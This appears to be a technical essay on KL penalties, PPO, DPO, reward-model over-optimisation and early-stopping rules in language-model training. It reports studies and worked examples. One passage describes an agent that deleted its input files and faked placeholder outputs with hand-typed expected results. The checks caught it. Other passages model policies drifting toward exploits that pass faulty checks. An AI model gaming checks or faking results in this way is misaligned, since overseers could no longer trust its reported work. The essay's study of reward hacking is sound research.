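Most RLHF systems have used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm with a second restraint that people often confuse with the KL penalty. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated them, and large steps based on outdated responses can wreck the policy.

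PPO therefore compares the policy with its own recent version, $\pi_t$, which wrote the batch. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the probability under $\pi_t$. It also estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much better the response scored than expected. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

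Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10% before the update. If the response did better than expected, raising the token's probability improves the objective only up to 12%, and if it did worse, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 8%.

This limits how far the policy can move in each batch but not over the whole run, because each new batch comes from the updated policy and the limits are set relative to that policy. If ten batches each raised a token's probability by the full 20%, it would go from 10% to 62%. The KL penalty is always measured from the starting model, so its pull grows as the policy moves away. A short run with small updates may not need the penalty, because the policy doesn't have time to move far.

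He and colleagues argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict. Each update has to stay near both the starting model and the current policy, and as those two move apart, fewer policies are near both. They replaced the arrangement with two KL penalties inside the objective, one towards the starting model with weight $\alpha$ and one towards the current policy with weight $1-\alpha$. This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two:

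$$\frac{1}{C}\,\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They tested this on 1,000 requests for help, with another language model as judge. Standard PPO beat the starting model 81% of the time, and the two versions with blended penalties beat it 88% and 90% of the time. The new versions also earned more reward for the same divergence.

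In theory, the blend should not allow that. If each round of training found its exact optimum, repeated rounds would settle at

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

which is the ordinary optimum for a penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$. No policy with the same divergence has a higher expected reward. The improvement must therefore come from better progress towards the optimum, which suggests that standard PPO was stopping well short of it.

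### Beta in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight from people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It works by running the formula for the optimum backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

$Z$ is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO puts the difference into the formula that reward models use for the probability of a human choice, and minimises

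$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

Here $\beta$ sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit the raters' preferences. Suppose 95% of raters prefer one of two responses, odds of 19 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other are 19 times the reference model's. With $\beta=2$ the factor is 4.4, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is 361.

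If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the policy favours that response more strongly, as the cross-entropy loss did in the one-weight classifier. The policy then stays close to the reference only because training ends or because learning about other prompts holds it back. The loss also depends only on how likely the two responses are relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely. Lambert describes a term that some researchers add to keep the preferred response likely.

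### Why some developers dropped the penalty

Many recent models learn to reason from verifiable rewards, which come from checking the result instead of from a model of human preferences. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run tests on code. Lambert's lecture argues that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and notes that developers of reasoning models often left out the KL penalty so that the models would learn more.

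*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, states that its developers removed the KL term from the reasoning training stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage rewards answers according to whether they are correct, though judge models grade some of them. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so the practice extends to some of the largest models with published weights.

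The most direct comparison comes from training agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), including Lambert, trained small models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but runs with the penalty earned less reward overall than runs without it, and the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. A penalty that trades reward for closeness to the reference model should lower reward anyway, so the finding does not establish that the penalty made the models worse at new tasks.

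The reference policy may be the wrong anchor for this kind of failure. Large training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. Responses can also come from slightly outdated weights. The policy that generated the response, called the sampling policy, then differs from the policy in training, and updates become unreliable. Ivison and colleagues found that instability grew after about ten turns of interaction and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

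Developers now counter this by discarding tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. The GLM-5 team ignored a token if one policy gave it more than twice the probability that the other did. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, which uses the absolute difference in probability instead. Suppose the two policies give a rare token probabilities of 0.01% and 0.03%, and a common token 50% and 65%. The GLM-5 rule would reject the rare token, where the gap hardly matters, while DPPO with their threshold of 0.1 would flag the common one.

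These checks keep training stable, but they do nothing to preserve old skills. The GLM-5 team found that training for one objective after another could erode earlier abilities, and added a final stage to recover them. In that stage, the policy writes responses and learns from the signal

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

computed for each token, where the teacher is a checkpoint from an earlier stage. The average of this signal is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. The team had therefore removed the KL term from the reasoning stage but made a KL divergence the whole objective of the last stage.

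Whether verifiable rewards are hard to exploit also depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their 14,601 training tasks, and it classified 76% as having checks too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job. They repaired most of these. In a light review of their trained agent on a standard test, they found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the expected results by hand. The test's checks caught both attempts, which scored zero. Weaker checks during training could have rewarded the same behaviour.

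### How far training moves without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may need less restraint than the formula for the optimum suggests. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a larger robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested skills that the new training had not covered. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

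To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to convergence. It had to tell even digits from odd ones, and for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%. They then chose the digit labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on how far the network's outputs moved from the original's.

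Reinforcement learning moves the model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just written. It can only reinforce responses that the model already gives sometimes, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever give. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test another explanation, that reinforcement learning also teaches the model from its mistakes. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning did, while a method that used wrong answers from another model did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning.

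They also proved that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under idealised conditions, on-policy training without a penalty converges to the policy that is closest to the starting one, in KL divergence, among all those that always succeed. Suppose the good answer and the exploit in the earlier example both pass a faulty check and the ordinary answer fails. The closest policy that always passes keeps the original nine-to-one ratio of good answers to exploits, so it gives the good answer 90% of the time and the exploit 10%. Its divergence from the starting policy is 2.3 nats. Training has avoided a collapse onto the exploit but has still made it ten times as common as before.

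The theorem gives no protection against an exploit that scores higher than every other answer. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the only optimal policy gives the exploit every time, so it is also the closest optimal policy. This is the usual situation with a learned reward model, which gives graded scores and can rate a flawed answer above every honest one. The result therefore supports dropping the penalty much more strongly for tasks with reliable pass-or-fail checks than for RLHF.

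Even in pass-or-fail tasks, the policy moves away from the starting model. Lambert shows a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and no penalty in which the divergence rose with the reward and then varied without a clear trend, a pattern Lambert considers healthy. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings hold for the largest models, and they did not study training on responses from older versions of the policy. The GLM-5 team trained its agents on such responses to avoid leaving processors idle during long tasks, so the evidence that policies stay close to the starting model without a penalty may not apply to that kind of training.

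## How much optimisation of a flawed reward is too much

A KL penalty or a KL budget limits how far the policy moves, but developers still have to decide how far is too far. To measure this directly, they would need a very large number of human ratings of the policy's answers, collected at many points during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Its experiments, run at OpenAI, gave the first careful measurements of over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward that the policy is trained on still rises while the gold reward falls.

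### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward was the score from a reward model with 6 billion weights, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A policy with 1.2 billion weights, fine-tuned on human-written answers, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way, trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion weights.

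They then optimised the policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. Some experiments used reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score.

One of the prompts was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million weights, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. It had a much higher proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

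### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

To compare the two methods, Gao and colleagues needed the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n there is a standard formula. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that score below it. For a single random response, every rank is equally likely. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, so responses near the very top become $n$ times as likely. The divergence is then

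$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 nats for $n=10$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$. Once $n$ is large, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that the same response never comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, however large $n$ is. The formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. It is therefore accurate for long responses, which almost never repeat, but can be far off for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment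 In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper limit by a more general method, along with limits for other measures of divergence.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations. Simple curves fitted the results well:

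$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's flaws pull the gold reward down as $d$ grows. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
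| Slope of the curve | $\alpha-2\beta d$ | $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The gold reward peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation. This corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At 16 nats, four times the divergence at the peak, the answers are no better than the starting policy's. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

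The curves are fairly flat near the top. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n keeps 91% of its maximum gain at half the ideal divergence and 83% at twice the ideal divergence. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 95% and 92%. A developer who locates the peak only roughly therefore loses little, and loses less by stopping too early than too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

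Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could improve further before the gold reward began to fall. $\beta$ changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the gold reward's peak for a proxy of a given size. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than guessing, which gives an average loss of 0.693 on test comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely changed this loss, from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. A larger policy with 6 billion weights started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

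Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it for PPO with a different family of models, using a proxy of 1.3 billion weights and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $x$, the average gold score is

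$$x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, every two points of proxy reward bring one point of gold reward. Optimisation is half as productive as it looks, but more of it always helps. (This can fail if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve.)

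Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. They associate noise with a lower $\alpha$ and unfamiliar responses with $\beta$.

If they are right, collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model should help. Under simple assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold reward at distance $d$. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for unlimited $k$.

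Real training may go wrong sooner than these experiments suggest. *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a post by the work's first author, leogao, lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it fits the comparisons imperfectly, and the comparisons may favour answers that only look good. The third gap is missing from these experiments because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

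### KL divergence and the amount of optimisation

Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. For example, a policy could start writing "do not" instead of "don't", which would increase the divergence but probably leave the proxy and gold rewards unchanged. A small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. So a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward.

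Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much proxy reward a given amount of KL can buy. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the gain in expected reward over the reference policy is exactly

$$\beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example with three possible answers and $\beta=1$, the two divergences are 1.95 and 0.83 nats. Their sum, 2.78, equals the rise in expected proxy reward from 0.14 to 2.92. Developers can estimate the whole trade-off before any training, using scored samples from the reference policy.

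On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, fell well short. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning therefore does not increase the proxy reward, which is one reason a given number of nats represents less optimisation under PPO than under best-of-n.

### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

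Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths. The penalties made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. Training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment would therefore have produced the same gold reward.

An idealised case shows why this is plausible. Suppose each round of training without a penalty multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $T$ rounds the policy is

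$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta T r(y)}$$

This is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/(\eta T)$. In the three-answer example with $\eta=0.1$, stopping after five rounds gives the exploit a 10% chance, the same as a penalty of 2, and stopping after ten gives it a 56% chance, the same as a penalty of 1. Training time acts as an inverse penalty, as in the comparison with ridge regression, but here the match is exact.

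Real training departs from this ideal. At the same divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the runs without one but the same gold reward, so the two kinds of run must have produced different policies. A reader of leogao's post pointed out that with a nearly perfect proxy, a higher proxy reward would also mean a higher gold reward, so the penalty would be better than early stopping. In reply, leogao guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to reach a given divergence, and that something odd happens in those extra steps.

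Another reader asked how much the penalised policies differed from the early-stopped ones. leogao had no data on this, and the evidence for equal gold reward was that the curves overlapped. Gao and colleagues had also seen signs that the result depends on other training settings. PPO's limit on each update complicates the comparison too, since it slows the policy's movement even without a KL penalty. In their runs, this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

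Later experiments suggest that the form of the penalty can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One divides $\beta$ by the stage number and keeps the starting model as the reference. The other keeps $\beta$ fixed but makes the current policy the new reference after each stage. If every stage reached its optimum, both methods would give the same policy. In practice, changing the reference gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. The paper suggests this is because changing the reference keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model has so far been reliable.

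A KL penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also reduce performance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports experiments in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With a single reward model, the gold reward stopped falling only when the penalty reached 0.2, which significantly reduced final performance. The experiments also used several reward models together, taking either their lowest score or their average minus an amount that increased with their disagreement. A penalty of 0.01 was then enough, with no notable loss of performance. Disagreement between the models identifies responses with unreliable scores, whereas a KL penalty discourages unusual responses whether or not their scores are reliable.

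### The same hump in direct preference optimisation

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

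Loosening the constraint first raised this win rate and then lowered it for all three methods. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference and over-optimised almost immediately. With loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-weight models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. When the decline begins this early, no example has been repeated yet, so repetition can't be the cause.

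The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a curve of the best-of-n type. The data therefore support the hump but don't determine its exact shape.

IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. IPO's loss, unlike DPO's, is lowest when the preferred response leads by a fixed margin, even if all the labels for a pair agree.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain two comparisons, one favouring A over B and the other favouring B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. It can do this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and C the other 98%, although nobody has rated C. In a small simulated task,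 all three methods shifted substantial probability to responses outside the data.

The training loss is also a poor guide to when to stop. Across checkpoints, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred was strongly related to the win rate. Developers need a separate measure of quality, just as they need held-out data to detect overfitting.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

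Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their simplified model, every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses suitable. A larger $p$ means more overlap between prompts, so comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

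$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds even if the policy knows every gold reward. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality about KL divergence implies that

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root of KL in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

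The limit from $M$ comes from counting responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. They provide no information about other responses, so the policy can at best pick the top one of these $2pM$. The highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

Suppose $M=300{,}000$ and $p=0.01$. Then $2pM$ is 6,000 and the logarithm is about 8.7, so a budget of more than 8.7 nats can't raise the limit:

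| KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain, 300,000 comparisons | Largest possible gain, 3 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00\sigma$ | $2.00\sigma$ |
| 4 | $2.83\sigma$ | $2.83\sigma$ |
| 8.7 | $4.17\sigma$ | $4.17\sigma$ |
| 11 | $4.17\sigma$ | $4.69\sigma$ |
| 20 | $4.17\sigma$ | $4.69\sigma$ |

Ten times the data supports only about 2.3 more nats and raises the maximum gain by an eighth.

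These figures are upper bounds, and a real policy may gain much less. Aouad and colleagues show what is achievable with a scheme that compares every pair within a small set of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has about 775 responses, of which about 8 suit any one prompt. Picking the best of 8 gains only about $1.4\sigma$. As the data grow, the gap narrows until the upper bound is at most about 1.4 times the scheme's gain. Nobody knows the right value of $p$ for a real dataset either, so the formula is more useful for estimating how the budget should grow than how large it should be.

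The ceiling levels off with more KL and never falls, whereas the gold reward in experiments often falls. In the proof, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A response that nobody has compared gets the average score, so optimisation can't shift the policy towards it by mistake. With such a proxy, the policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward however far optimisation goes. A real reward model can give high scores to responses unlike any in its data, and optimisation then makes the policy more likely to produce those responses.

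Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of training data using a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. A fixed policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The proxy then selected from these by best-of-$n$, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of $n$.

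For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so returns to data diminish fast. With the larger proxies and accurate labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$. It also fitted well when random noise had changed a third of the labels, and when an approximation of the KL-penalised optimum replaced best-of-n. The gold rewards did not follow bell curves exactly, so the pattern seems to hold despite some departure from the theory.

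The researchers did not train a policy in this experiment, and they again used the gold model in place of people. They also used the gold reward to find the best $n$, which developers usually can't do.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires no gold scores during training. Developers only need to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be. The rule applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward for each one.

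They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Written as a list of numbers $\eta$, these frequencies give the policy's expected reward by simple multiplication and addition:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

If we treat each list as a point in space, the achievable points form a solid with flat sides, and every reward function corresponds to a direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

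Suppose policies are points on a flat map, where the proxy reward increases fastest to the north and the true reward increases fastest 60° east of north. Optimising the proxy moves the policy north, and each kilometre adds 1 point of proxy reward and $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$ points of true reward. The path then meets a wall running north-west, beyond which no policy exists. Following the wall north-west still adds $\cos 45^\circ\approx 0.71$ points of proxy reward per kilometre, but this direction is 105° away from the true reward's, so the true reward falls by about 0.26 points per kilometre.

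Developers don't know the true direction, but they may be confident that it lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle $a$ with the proxy's direction, it could be as much as $a+\theta$ away from the true one. The true reward could start to fall once that total exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos a<\sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as

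$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The factor $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$ is the fastest possible rate of gain, counting only directions in which policies can differ. Training stops when the rate drops below 87% of this maximum if $\theta=60^\circ$, or below 17% if $\theta=10^\circ$.

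If the rate of gain only declines along the path, this rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward, where the worst case is taken over every true reward of a given size within the angle $\theta$. If the rate sometimes rises, the rule still prevents a fall in true reward but may stop too early. If the true reward lies outside the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the fall can be as large as with no stopping rule.

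Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal and a cliff edge. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. This is because the rule stops optimisation when any possible true reward would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller for proxies close to the true reward.

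The hard part in practice is bounding the angle. Critics of the approach say that Goodhart's law mostly concerns proxies that fail completely in new circumstances. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people began to breed snakes to collect it. Before then, the number of dead snakes might have looked like an excellent measure of progress, and an angle estimated then would have been far too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the reward model's training data or from expert judgements. Such estimates are safe only if the data or judgements cover the behaviour that optimisation will eventually produce. The frequencies $\eta$ are also resource-intensive to estimate in large environments, so the rule is not yet a practical tool for language models.

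The early-stopping rule considers only policies along one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also found the policy with the best worst case among all policies. It maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of $\eta$ perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with $\tan\theta$. Training can safely maximise this penalised objective if the bound on the angle is correct.

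## Unfinished optimisation, or finished optimisation of another objective

Karwowski and colleagues developed two remedies for a flawed reward, a rule for stopping training early and a penalised objective that lets training run to the end. The first looks like unfinished optimisation, and the second like finished optimisation of another objective. The distinction matters to anyone who tries to predict a model's behaviour by asking which behaviour would score best in training.

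### An argument from incomplete training

A critic of that way of predicting could argue as follows:

1. To describe training as optimisation is to predict the model from the optimum of its training objective.
2. Standard training does not reach that optimum, and engineers do not mean it to.
3. Such predictions therefore do not carry over to real models.

Some researchers do make such predictions. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has argued that we should expect a reinforcement learning agent to maximise reward in the situations it meets during training, because gradient descent selects for that.

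The two premises do not establish the conclusion on their own, though, because a model can miss the optimum and still have the predicted property. The one-weight classifier never reaches a minimum of its loss, but any positive weight classifies both examples correctly. In the example with three possible answers, a KL penalty of 0.5 keeps the policy short of the highest expected reward, yet the policy still gives the exploit 99% of the time. With a penalty of 2, it does so 10% of the time, so a prediction of 100% would be badly wrong. The argument works only in cases where stopping short changes the predicted property.

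### The redescription reply

A defender of the optimisation view can reply that the critic has picked the wrong objective. A run with an L2 penalty misses the minimum of the loss because it was minimising the penalised objective instead. Likewise, a policy that maximised the reward alone would always give the exploit, but one that maximised the KL-penalised objective would give it 10% of the time, as the trained policy does.

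Engineers chose the penalty and would usually be content with the penalised optimum, so this answers the claim that they do not intend training to reach its optimum. It does not show that training reaches that optimum. He and colleagues' results suggest that standard PPO stops well short of the optimum even with its KL penalty, and Cai and colleagues found that language models were not at a minimum even after allowing for weight decay.

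The reply can also cover early stopping, at least in simple cases. Suppose the loss is $(w-c)^2$, training starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. After $T$ steps, the weight is $(1-0.8^T)\,c$. An L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ has its minimum at $2c/(2+\lambda)$. The two are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{2\times 0.8^T}{1-0.8^T}$$

Ten steps correspond to a penalty of 0.24 and twenty steps to 0.023. An engineer can calculate the matching penalty without knowing the best-fitting value $c$, because the penalty does not depend on it.

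The reply works much better for some practices than for others. The table runs roughly from the best match to the worst:

| Practice | Objective that could replace the original | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, plain gradient descent | Loss plus the squared size of the weights | Exact at every step, though normalisation layers can leave the objective without a minimum |
| KL penalty | Expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence | Exact, with a formula for the optimum |
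| Dropout | Average loss over the smaller networks that dropout could select | Exact, but reduces to a simple penalty only in special cases such as linear regression |
| Early stopping in linear regression | Loss plus a separate penalty for each axis | Exact, but the penalties depend on the inputs and the stopping time |
| Early stopping in RLHF | Expected reward with a KL penalty that weakens as training continues | Exact in an idealised case, approximate at best in real runs |
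| Decoupled decay in AdamW | Loss with a limit on the size of each weight | Holds only if training converges |
| Early stopping in deep networks | None known in general | No comparable theorem |

The reply is therefore strong for a KL penalty, which developers add because they distrust the reward, but weak for language model pretraining, where AdamW is common and most runs end when the computing budget runs out.

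### Two runs that end at the same weight

Suppose two engineers train a weight $w$ on the loss $(w-3)^2$. One runs plain gradient descent and stops after ten steps. The other adds an L2 penalty of 0.24 and trains to convergence. Both end with a weight of 2.68.

The two models are identical, so no test of their behaviour could show which engineer had finished optimising. That depends on how the weights were produced, which cannot be determined from the weights alone. If the halted model has a property that someone attributes to incomplete training, the converged model must have it too.

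The two procedures come apart when something about the training changes:

| Change | Halted run | Converged run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| The best-fitting value is 5 instead of 3 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Training starts at 1 instead of 0 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| The loss is twice as steep | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Training continues for ten more steps | 2.97 | 2.68 |

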